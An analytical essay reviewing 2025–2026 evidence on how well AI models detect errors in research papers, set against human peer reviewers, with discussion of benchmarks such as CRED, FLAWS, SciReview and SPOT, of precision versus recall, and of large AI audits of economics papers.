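The marking may also have biased the ranking. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, judged the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them, and the top scorer is also an Anthropic model. A judge may recognise and favour a related model's style, or interpret a vague remark as the related model intended. Using two judges does little to reduce this risk, since both come from the same company and may share the same bias. The fixed key limits the bias because the judges only have to decide whether a review names a particular error, not how good the review is.

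In Zhang and Abernethy's test on withdrawn papers, the choice of judge changed scores by up to 32 points. If the judges here had inflated every score by that much, Opus 5.5 would actually have found 64% of the errors, still more than twice the human rate, and the weakest model would have found 21%, which is below the human rate. By this rough calculation, the best models' lead over individual reviewers looks safe, but the order of the models and the weaker models' lead are less certain. Having another company's model mark the same reviews would be an easy way to check.

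Neither news report counts false alarms, so part of the high recall could come from stock objections that a model raises against any clinical trial. Running the models on the papers without the planted errors would show how often this happens. Geekweek also reports that the AI pointed out shortcomings in renowned journals. Some of these may be real mistakes that the journals' reviewers missed, and others may be false alarms. Someone would have to check them by hand to tell which.

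### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared whole reviews instead of counting errors. To get human reviews of the highest possible quality, they used rapidPeer, a service that Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science developed. It pays outside experts to read a draft from start to finish and write at least one and a half to two pages of advice before the author submits it to a journal. The data cover 124 manuscripts and 134 reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high.

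Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5.5, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it received the anonymised paper and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, with no tools. In the tuned condition, it had instructions written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. A model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then judged which review was better. The judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

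The human reviews never won. *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the detailed figures. On a scale from 0 to 10, Claude averaged 8.7 and the experts 6.0. Claude won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources. The gaps were widest on sources (9.55 against 4.73) and on figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95), where the experts scored low because many had not commented on them. Without web search, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources. Much of its lead therefore came from looking up literature and covering every part of the paper, neither of which has much to do with catching bad statistics.

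A preference for the way language models write did not explain why the AI reviews won. King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. Length did not explain the result either, because Claude's reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were about equally long. In another 416 comparisons, Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model judged. The rewriting test changed only the style of the reviews, so it does not show whether a paper's polish misleads the model reviewing it.

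Three former editors of major journals provided a human check. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that they did not know one review in each pair came from an AI. Each judged ten pairs, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. They agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. The editors must have judged some of the same pairs for their agreement to be measured, so the 30 judgments cover fewer than 30 papers. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that only a machine would prefer these reviews.

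### Fewer wrong claims

A well-liked review can still misdescribe the paper. King and Worthington therefore split the reviews into statements about the manuscript, removed any sign of who wrote them, and had a model check each one against the text. A statement counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, such as a complaint that a paper has no robustness checks (repeats of the analysis under different assumptions) when its fifth section reports them.

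By this standard, 15.9% of the human experts' statements were wrong (152 of 956), compared with 5.5% of Claude's in the matched condition (57 of 1,039). About 64% of the human reviews and 37% of Claude's contained at least one wrong statement. People re-checked 90 of the checking model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had marked a correct statement by Claude as wrong. King and Worthington also added 258 statements in which a few changed words reversed the meaning. The checking model flagged all of them and none of an equal number of true statements.

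This last result is impressive, though checking a given sentence against a document is easier than reviewing.

The count of wrong statements covers only some false alarms. Suppose a reviewer complains that the report on job-training centres gives no sample sizes, although a table lists them. The check would mark that complaint as wrong. If another reviewer complained that 400 trainees are far too few to estimate a centre's success rate, the complaint would pass because nothing in the report contradicts it, even though a margin of about 5 points either way is good enough for most purposes. Claude's lower rate of wrong statements is good evidence that it reads papers more carefully than the experts did, but its rate of unjustified criticism could be higher or lower than 5.5%.

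### Why the better review may not find more errors

None of these results measure recall, because nobody knows which errors the 124 manuscripts contained. Claude and a human expert could both review the training report and miss that the 20 weakest centres would have improved without coaching. If Claude also suggested six relevant studies and a clearer chart, it would rightly win the comparison, but neither review would warn the reader that the report's main conclusion is wrong.

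GPT-5.5 and the editors could not have noticed such a gap, because they compared the reviews without reading the paper. In a later check, King and Worthington also gave GPT-5.5 the manuscript, and it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. But a judge with the manuscript can penalise a review for missing an error only if the judge finds that error itself. If Claude and GPT-5.5 tend to overlook the same flaws, the comparison will not reveal them.

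RapidPeer also instructs its reviewers to help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. An expert who follows this advice may write a page about framing and only a sentence about a doubtful regression. The *BMJ* reviewers had a different job, which included saying whether the paper should be published. King and Worthington note that they did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers. Researchers can count missed errors with the *BMJ* papers and with CRED, a benchmark of errors in research papers.

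Judging each criticism separately comes closer to measuring precision. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists do this for human and AI reviews. The team reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of the 78 papers in its benchmark. It also compared its own reviewing tool with two others. Multiplying each tool's average number of comments by its precision shows roughly how many correct comments an author would receive.

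| Tool | Comments per review | Precision | Valid comments | Invalid comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 10.7 | 7.9 |

CMU's tool has by far the best precision, but OpenAIReview makes more than twice as many valid comments. An overseer who rejects a report after a single complaint should prefer the CMU tool. An overseer with time to check 19 comments by hand may prefer OpenAIReview, if its valid comments point out serious errors and not just small ones.

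### Two journals with opposite results

Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with those of the human reviewers, who raised more detailed and more varied points. The AI reviews also paid less attention to interpretation and originality, according to *Just Ask the Model*, a study of AI research evaluation. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks critical judgment and awareness of context.

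King and Worthington cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) that found the opposite. Two editors read reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews an AI had written. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

The two results are compatible. A review that raises fewer kinds of points can still be clearer or more useful to an editor, and the studies differ in the models, the journals and the measure of success. The *BMJ Open* result is less discouraging than it sounds for someone checking statistics, because a narrow review that catches a wrong baseline is more useful for that purpose than a broad one that misses it. Neither study counted how many known errors the models and the human reviewers each found.

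### A review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference that reviewed its submissions in late 2025. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

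The system examined each paper in five stages, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the evaluations and correctness stages, it could run Python code to test the paper's mathematics and code snippets. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, and revised it. In a test with planted flaws, the system found substantially more of them than a model that wrote a review in one go. That comparison did not include human reviewers.

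Authors and programme committee members then submitted 5,834 responses to an optional survey about individual reviews, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria, with their biggest lead, 0.67 points, on identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents found AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Written comments mentioned misread equations and tables, a serious weakness in an overseer that is supposed to check numbers.

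People chose whether to respond, and the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher judges than committee members, the different mix alone would lower the average for human reviews. Comparing ratings within each group avoids this problem, and the differences between human and AI reviews were larger among authors than among committee members. All respondents also knew which review came from the AI, and some may have looked for its mistakes.

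King and Worthington found the opposite on accuracy. Claude made about a third as many wrong statements as the experts did. The simplest explanation is that they used a newer model. They also checked statements against the manuscripts, while the AAAI survey recorded impressions. Some of the "human" reviews at AAAI may also have been partly written by AI, since Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have begun to use it against explicit guidance. The rapidPeer reviews are probably less affected, because many predate ChatGPT and King and Worthington saw no change in style or quality over the years.

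Committee members thought the AI and human reviews caught different things. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would likely have caught. If they were right, using both kinds of review would find more errors than using either alone, a benefit that can't be measured by testing one against the other. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Some of the 55.6% may have already reached the same view, while others may have dismissed a valid objection.

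## Errors planted in economics and other research papers

The AAAI-26 survey recorded opinions, so it could not measure recall, which requires a list of known errors. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) notes that few large collections exist of real papers whose authors have acknowledged specific mistakes. Researchers therefore plant errors themselves, as the *BMJ* team did in its clinical trials. In 2026, the best recall on tests of this kind ranged from 62% to 99%, partly because of how the researchers chose the errors.

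### CRED and the 99% result

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wanted AI to check their 1,000 AI-written policy evaluations, so they first had to test how well it could do this. They began with a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which classifies the errors a policy evaluation can contain. Their September 2026 results use version 0.92 of the codebook, which they expect to keep revising. They claim only that it covers the most important concerns.

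A policy evaluation estimates the effect of a tax, subsidy, law or regulation. It can go wrong in its data, in how it separates the policy's effect from other influences, or in the numbers it reports. The census paper could have errors in all three. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott argue that a reliable verifier should report every false claim in the paper.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott define a verifier as a language model together with the software that instructs it and organises its work. Their main test covers 80 configurations, and each paper in it contains one known error. They also track the cost of each configuration, which shows the cheapest way to reach any given recall.

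About eighteen months before these results, the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about 83%. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%.

Prices fell even faster. The lowest price for 50% recall dropped about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for 20% recall dropped more than 400-fold in eight months. A verifier that finds only one error in five can be useful when combined with other cheap ones. Five of them would together find up to 67% of the errors (1 − 0.8⁵) if, unlike human reviewers, they did not tend to miss the same ones. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups made up largely of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were highly cost-effective.

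The 99% applies only to papers with a single error. In a separate test of 18 configurations, which left out some of the newest models, recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. Few flawed reports have exactly one flaw. An *Economist* article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) reports that when the two economists ran an AI verifier on their 1,000 papers, it found errors in every one. Perhaps a verifier that has found one serious problem searches less thoroughly for others, as Greenhalgh said of busy human reviewers.

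Even a modest fall in recall can make a verifier much less likely to find every error in a report. Suppose a report contains five errors and the verifier finds each one independently. It would find all five 95% of the time with 99% recall, but only 59% of the time with 90% recall. At 90% recall, an author who corrected every error the verifier found would still have a flawed report about four times in ten.

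Language models can also answer the same request differently each time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tried to limit this by giving their verifiers some fixed, non-random steps, and they tested repeatability on ten configurations. Average recall doesn't show whether a verifier misses the same errors on every run. If a verifier with 90% recall misses a different 10 errors out of 100 each time, a second run would catch most of them, but if it misses the same 10, running it again wastes money.

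Verifiers also state how confident they are, but the two economists found these scores too poorly calibrated to use for deciding when a report can skip human review. If only 70% of the reports that a verifier rated 90% likely to be sound were actually sound, three times as many flawed reports as expected would get through without a human check.

The precision test used another model, Codex 5.5 at its high setting, which had the best recall when the researchers selected it. An expert, Bente Presse, adjudicated the findings in this test. Codex 5.6 Sol's precision can't be inferred from the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with 20 flawed ones, a verifier with 99% recall would have a precision of 67% if it wrongly flagged 1% of the sound claims, but 17% if it flagged 10%. A newer model may have improved on both measures, or it may have gained some of its recall by flagging claims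 more readily.

### FLAWS: errors that models wrote

For FLAWS (November 2025), Xi and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 plant errors in 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages per claim so that the claim no longer held. The errors had to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the text alone. Xi and colleagues did not use a codebook of error types because they thought a fixed list would leave gaps and might not suit a given paper.

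Most of these errors never reached the benchmark. For each error, a fresh copy of the model that wrote it first judged whether the error was too easy. If not, the researchers inserted the error into the paper and asked the model to find it. They discarded every error the model found. Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors remained, compared with 39% of Gemini's 4,025. The researchers then dropped papers that failed to compile and drew one error for each remaining paper, which left 713 paper-error pairs.

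GPT-5 scored best, with 39.1% when it could return ten excerpts and 19.2% when it could return three. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2% with ten excerpts, and the other three models scored between 20% and 23%. All five models are now more than a year old, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

The detection rates were also low by design, because the test discarded errors that a model found during filtering. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors it faced (53%), and Gemini found 47%, though the prompt stated that someone had broken one of the paper's claims. This selection effect keeps the test hard, but it also means that 39% is not a general detection rate for 2025. It may also have distorted the ranking, since the filter removed the errors that GPT-5 and Gemini found easiest but did not do the same for the other three models.

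People inspected 59 planted errors from each model and judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors. The rest restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation that the paper already had.

### SciReview: errors that experts wrote

In the 2026 benchmark *SciReview*, experts write the research texts, then an expert in the field inserts a few errors and explains each one. The rules exclude falsehoods with no support in the text and mistakes a reader could catch by looking up a fact. According to a second summary of *SciReview*, a reader can find the remaining errors only by working through the argument again from the information in the passage. The researchers sorted the errors by difficulty, based on how many of three leading models caught each one.

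OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall, 62%. No model found every error in more than one of the texts. The researchers then disqualified any run with even one false alarm. GPT-5.4 fell to 10%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reviews the experts rated highest overall, scored 45%.

If a disqualified run scores zero and GPT-5.4's recall was about the same in runs with and without false alarms, only about one run in six had no false alarms (0.10 / 0.62 = 0.16). Even if only 10% of its complaints were false, a model that made 15 per run would avoid false alarms in only 21% of its runs (0.9¹⁵).

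The second summary suggests that high recall without a penalty can hide a reliance on surface patterns, but the fall from 62% to 10% doesn't establish this. A model could reason carefully about every planted error and still add a dubious complaint, because the first scoring rule didn't penalize it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI auditors for code and scientific results, gives a simpler explanation. An auditor can reach any recall by raising more objections, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate and the instructions the auditor was given. Of these two models, Gemini would probably suit an overseer who rejects a report after a single complaint.

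### Three newer tests

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 error types. The models found nearly all the errors in the first version, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting information as well as altering it. One paper lost a statistical transformation that its meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) needed, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

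GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors at its high reasoning setting, and the worst of the eleven systems found 30. Together, the eleven found 93, and all seven errors they missed were deletions. If their misses had been independent, they would together have missed far fewer than one error in 100. Adding more models therefore helps a great deal, but not with errors that all of them tend to miss.

Pooling also leaves a lot to read, since the eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not check which of the comments that weren't about the planted errors were right, so the test gives no precision figure.

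In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, the statistics economists use. The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of them. Six models together caught 83.3%.

OpenAIReview goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. This helped most with faulty reasoning, where recall was 68.4%, compared with 36.8% for a model that read the whole paper at once. It helped less with altered formulas, which a reader can often catch within a single passage. Like faulty reasoning, many statistical flaws are spread across a document. For example, the drop-out classifier's accuracy appears far from the table needed to interpret it.

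The third test also measures false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They planted only four errors in each copy of a paper and kept a clean copy for comparison. Their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with code and algebra software, did best on the astrophysics papers, finding 70.6% of the errors. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions did best on the machine-learning papers, finding 81.1%.

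Longer instructions helped the weaker models a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3% when given 978 lines of instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, but GPT-5.5 hardly changed (60.5% to 61.3%). Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone, and 91% when it could write and run Python checks.

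Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on the clean copies. This is encouraging, but Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear complaints as false positives, and vague ones can take up just as much of an overseer's time.

Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED, while the best systems here found between 71% and 81% of the errors. Codex 5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, and current models would very likely do better on these three tests too. But newer models can't be the whole explanation, because the best models of February 2026 already found about 83% of the errors in CRED, while GPT-5.5, which Litvak ran in June, found 71 of Litvak's 100. Litvak's errors were probably harder to find, because each paper contained ten of them, a condition under which CRED's verifiers also did worse, and because Litvak had deliberately replaced the easy ones.

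### Which of the four flaws the tests cover

None of the headline results is specific to misused shrinkage or invented confidence measures. CRED's 99% is an average over the errors in its test, FLAWS does not categorize its errors, and *SciReview* groups its errors by difficulty. The table therefore shows where each flaw could come up, judging by each benchmark's subject and rules.

| Flaw | CRED | FLAWS | *SciReview* |
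|---|---|---|---|
| Misused shrinkage | Probably rare, since few policy evaluations rank many units | Only if a paper's main claim depends on it | Only if the passage gives the formula or the figures |
| Wrong baselines | Central, since a policy's effect needs a comparison | Likely, since many papers compare a new method with older ones | Possible |
| Selection effects | Relevant to most evaluations | Only if the text reveals them | Only if the passage reveals them |
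| Invented confidence measures | A false p-value is one of the intended targets | Only if the text contradicts the figure | Only if a reader can recalculate the figure |

Wrong baselines are tested most directly, in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026). The paper concerns the assumptions that let a researcher read a comparison as the effect of a policy. One common design, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. It works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. That assumption fails when a report compares the 20 weakest training centres with average ones.

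The study planted 33 defects of eleven kinds in a test document, and an AI auditor that checked for each kind separately found 29 (88%). Giving the auditor the relevant passages raised this only to 30, so it probably missed most of the others because it misjudged the text, not because it failed to find it. The result is promising for an overseer with a checklist. But all the defects were in one document, and according to the study, its margins of error do not extend to real papers.

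The most telling case for selection effects is one of Litvak's seven missed deletions. Litvak removed the original paper's statements that the researchers had planned their analysis in advance and had reported every measure, experimental condition and exclusion. Without those statements, readers could no longer rule out that the researchers had tried many analyses and published the best. No system flagged this. Litvak compares the result with AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at spotting deleted passages even when they had both the original and edited documents.

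This is a single, ambiguous case. Many honest papers lack such a statement, so a model that asked every author about unreported analyses would have got credit here but also made many unfounded complaints. FLAWS and *SciReview* avoid this problem by requiring errors that a reader can detect from the text. That requirement also excludes a report that tested 20 subgroups but mentions only women over 50.

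The numerical checks by Zubeldia and colleagues come closest to testing whether models catch invented confidence figures. A model that can detect percentages adding up to 110 could probably also work out that a sample of 25 trainees cannot give a margin of error of ±3 points. But nothing in the report would prompt that calculation, because no second number contradicts the margin. A report that states only "confidence: 93%" gives the model even less to check.

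No comparable test exists for misused shrinkage. A useful one would plant the mistakes described earlier, such as giving all units the same weight or shrinking estimates twice, in otherwise sound reports. It would also need to include reports that use shrinkage correctly, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by flagging every adjusted estimate.

### What planted errors cannot show

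Planted errors can be too easy to catch because the rest of the paper is unchanged. If someone changes an effect from 1.5 to 15 points in the summary, the table still gives the right figure. When an AI system picks the wrong control group at the start of its analysis, every later table, chart and conclusion follows from that choice, so the report is internally consistent. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model edit several passages to plant one error, and their human checkers saw no surface inconsistencies. But the paper's results still came from the original, correct method.

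Planted errors can also be too hard to find, as in FLAWS, where the filter removed those a model could find, or so minor that they hardly count as errors. Biswas and colleagues had two people inspect 35 of the flaws that GPT-5.4 had planted for the AAAI-26 test. They agreed that 22 were errors a review should mention and that nine were too minor to bring up. A reviewer who mentioned every error worth mentioning and no others would therefore score only between 63% and 74% on that sample. Litvak spot-checked the 100 psychology errors but did not verify each one by hand.

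A model's recall also depends on the mix of errors. A model that finds 95% of arithmetic slips and 20% of unreported analyses would have a recall of 57.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. The same model's recall would be 27.5% on real reports in which unreported analyses make up nine-tenths of the errors. Nobody knows the real mix for empirical papers, and Zubeldia and colleagues say their mix may not match it.

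Litvak suggests estimating the mix of error types in real papers from the errors that models find there. If a model finds 10% of the planted errors of some type, each error of that type it finds in real papers would count as ten. The method fails for a type that no model can find, because there are no detections to scale up. It also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones of the same type, which is in doubt.

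A benchmark cannot test for a type of error that its designers never thought of. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge this by presenting their results as detection under a given classification. The same limit applies when a model writes the errors. GPT-5 can plant only mistakes it can invent, and it readily recognised most of them as easy. If the report's author, the model that plants the errors and the model that looks for them all share a misunderstanding, the resulting error would never enter the test.

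A small experiment with natural errors gave a much less favourable result than the 99%. The economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes Toda's summary that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, though ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Some of the models may have seen the corrections in training, which should have made the task easier. Four papers is a very small sample, and finding faulty proofs differs from finding bad statistics. The experiment also predates Codex 5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how well that model would find natural errors.

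## Errors that nobody planted: known mistakes, large audits and false alarms

Natural errors are harder to study than planted ones, because someone first has to confirm that they are errors. Some researchers test models only on mistakes that a paper's own authors have admitted, so the errors are already confirmed. Others run a model over hundreds of papers and count the problems it flags. Such audits drew a lot of attention in the autumn of 2026, when one reported 2,035 problems in the work of two prominent economists and another reported 872 "major errors" in astrophysics. It is much less clear how many of those flags were correct.

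### Mistakes that authors admitted

Son and colleagues built SPOT, the benchmark in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from notes that authors had left when withdrawing papers from the preprint server arXiv and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. A model removed comments that did not point to a specific section, figure, equation or table, then those that a reader could not verify from the paper alone. Only 273 of the remaining cases were recent enough to use. Son and colleagues kept an error only if the paper's authors had confirmed it, and two groups of people checked the entries. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

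In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 performed best of ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and the other eight models found 6% or less. Four runs of o3 combined found about 38% on average, roughly twice as many as a single run, so many of its misses were due to chance.

The 6.1% precision figure looks worse than it is because complaints outside the answer key count as false even when they are valid. If o3 found about 19 of the 91 errors at that precision, it made about 315 complaints, or nearly four per paper. Had it found all 91 errors with the same number of complaints, its measured precision would still have been only 29%. In *To Err Is Human*, the hand check confirmed 263 of 316 complaints about published AI papers, or 83%. That study used a newer model and counted small mistakes too, so its 83% doesn't carry over to o3, but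 it does suggest that 6.1% is best read as a lower limit.

SPOT also has only four errors in statistical reporting, compared with 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 mismatches between numbers in the text, tables and figures. In four runs, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs and none of the duplicated images, so its overall recall depends heavily on the mix of error types.

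The models in this test are now more than a year and a half old. Recall on CRED rose steeply over nearly the same period, so current models very likely do much better on SPOT too. Testing them properly would require new papers, though, because the training data of a model trained in 2026 may include the corrections and retraction notices.

Zhang and Abernethy's mid-2025 test on withdrawn papers also relied on authors' admissions, which are a skewed sample of errors. An author who withdraws a paper has usually seen something hard to dispute, such as a broken proof. A researcher who tried twenty subgroups and published one doesn't come across an error like that, and critics can rarely prove that the other nineteen were tried. SPOT requires authors to confirm each error, which makes its answer key reliable but favours the errors that are easiest to prove.

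In a single case from 2026 that is closer to statistics, several language models found data leakage in a paper on gesture recognition. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the program during training. In gesture recognition, this can happen when recordings of the same person end up in both the training and test sets. The program may then do well partly because it has learned how those people move, so its accuracy is a poor guide to how it would do with new people. A reader can suspect leakage from how a paper describes splitting its data, or from implausibly high accuracy, but confirming it may require the data. One paper isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the case would be stronger evidence if the same models had also found no leakage in similar papers that split their data properly.

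In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) found that some models did very well on the four flawed theory papers with human guidance. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 constructed valid counterexamples for a 1985 paper by Tirole, and its corrected proof for a 1992 paper by Kocherlakota was more elegant than the published correction. Claude Opus 4.8 was weaker at the mathematics but showed better economic judgment. Models like these are therefore more useful to an overseer who already suspects a particular step than to one who hands over the whole paper without guidance.

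### A thousand AI-written papers and a hundred human ones

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's 1,000 policy evaluations, produced by a project called APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation), had no answer key. According to the *Economist* article that Cowen quotes, the AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of the papers, and some of these errors invalidated a paper's main result. The people responsible for the papers ran this audit themselves, so there was no separate author response. The result is more believable because it counts against their own work.

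Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's automated scans flagged the 842 papers. Experts did not check the full collection, so the count's reliability depends on how often the verifier reports a severe error in a paper that has none.

Let *s* be the share of papers that really contain a severe error, *r* the chance that the verifier flags such a paper, and *f* the chance that it flags a paper without one. The share it flags is then *rs* + *f*(1 − *s*), which gives

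*s* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose *r* is 95%. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of the papers without a severe error, the true share is (0.842 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 88%. If it wrongly flags 40% of them, the true share is 80%. A rate of 40% is plausible, since a verifier that wrongly reports a severe error in just 1% of claims would flag about 40% of papers with 50 sound claims each. But if it wrongly flags 80%, the true share falls to 28%. The conclusion that most APE papers are seriously flawed therefore holds even if the verifier wrongly flags 40% of the papers without a severe error, but not if it wrongly flags 80%.

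*The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that sells checks of research papers, to compare these papers with human work. Refine randomly selected 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. Several leading AI models reviewed them, and a human reviewer quickly checked the results for serious errors. The reviews raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. One paper in ten contained at least one grave error. The other issues concerned interpretation or disagreements between tables and text.

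If each of the ten bad papers had a single grave error, grave errors made up about one in 400 of the issues. Most of the other issues may well be valid, and an author might be glad to hear about them before publication, but they give no reason to distrust a paper's conclusion. The first number alone would therefore make the best economics journals look much less reliable than these results suggest.

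The one-in-ten figure is also imprecise. With 100 papers, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%, even if the human reviewer made no mistakes. A quick check can remove a false alarm among the serious flags, but it is unlikely to find a serious error that all the models missed. Refine also has a commercial interest in showing that good journals need its product, although the random sample prevented it from picking easy targets.

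*The Economist* warns that the 84% figure for AI and the 10% figure for people come from exercises that are not directly comparable. The difference in checking alone is enough to distort the comparison, because a person looked over the serious errors in the journal papers, while the APE figure comes from an automated scan. The journal papers had also passed peer review at the most selective journals in the field, whereas nobody had selected the APE papers for quality. A fair comparison would run one verifier on a shuffled mix of both kinds of paper and have experts judge the serious errors it flags without knowing who wrote the papers. The gap is so wide that AI-written papers would probably still do worse, but nobody knows by how much.

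### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In October 2026, an anonymous reader of the blog Marginal Revolution published an AI audit of 138 papers connected with Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their work on inequality and wealth taxation. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) passed on the audit's count of 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. He called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments that depend on it.

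The procedure was more careful than most. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They recalculated the main results from the researchers' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. They also checked whether cited works supported the claims attributed to them. A third AI agent then tried to refute every problem they reported and discarded those it could refute. It also looked for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the rest by severity.

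AI did all of this checking. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) notes that the project's website cites no independent review of the complete findings. An adjudicator that tries to refute flags should remove many careless ones, but it may accept a false flag for the same reason the auditors raised it.

Recalculation doesn't remove this risk either. *The Economist* describes an experiment in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, the AI was at fault about as often as the human researchers, though with better models the humans were at fault in a larger share of cases.

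One example shows why someone who knows the subject has to check the audit's findings. In July 2026, Ben Tippet and Zucman published a discussion paper proposing a minimum tax of 2% a year on British households with more than £100 million. Personal income tax already paid would count towards the minimum. They estimated that the tax would raise £10.41 billion in 2026. The audit used tax rates from research that the paper cites and got about £8.01 billion, which is 23% lower. It graded the difference as a major problem.

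This could be a real error. If wealthy households already pay more income tax than Tippet and Zucman assumed, the new tax would bring in less. But they may have had a good reason to use different rates, in which case the audit shows only that the estimate is sensitive to an assumption. EconoTimes reports that the project found no response from Tippet and Zucman to this calculation. That doesn't support either reading, especially since the audit had only just appeared.

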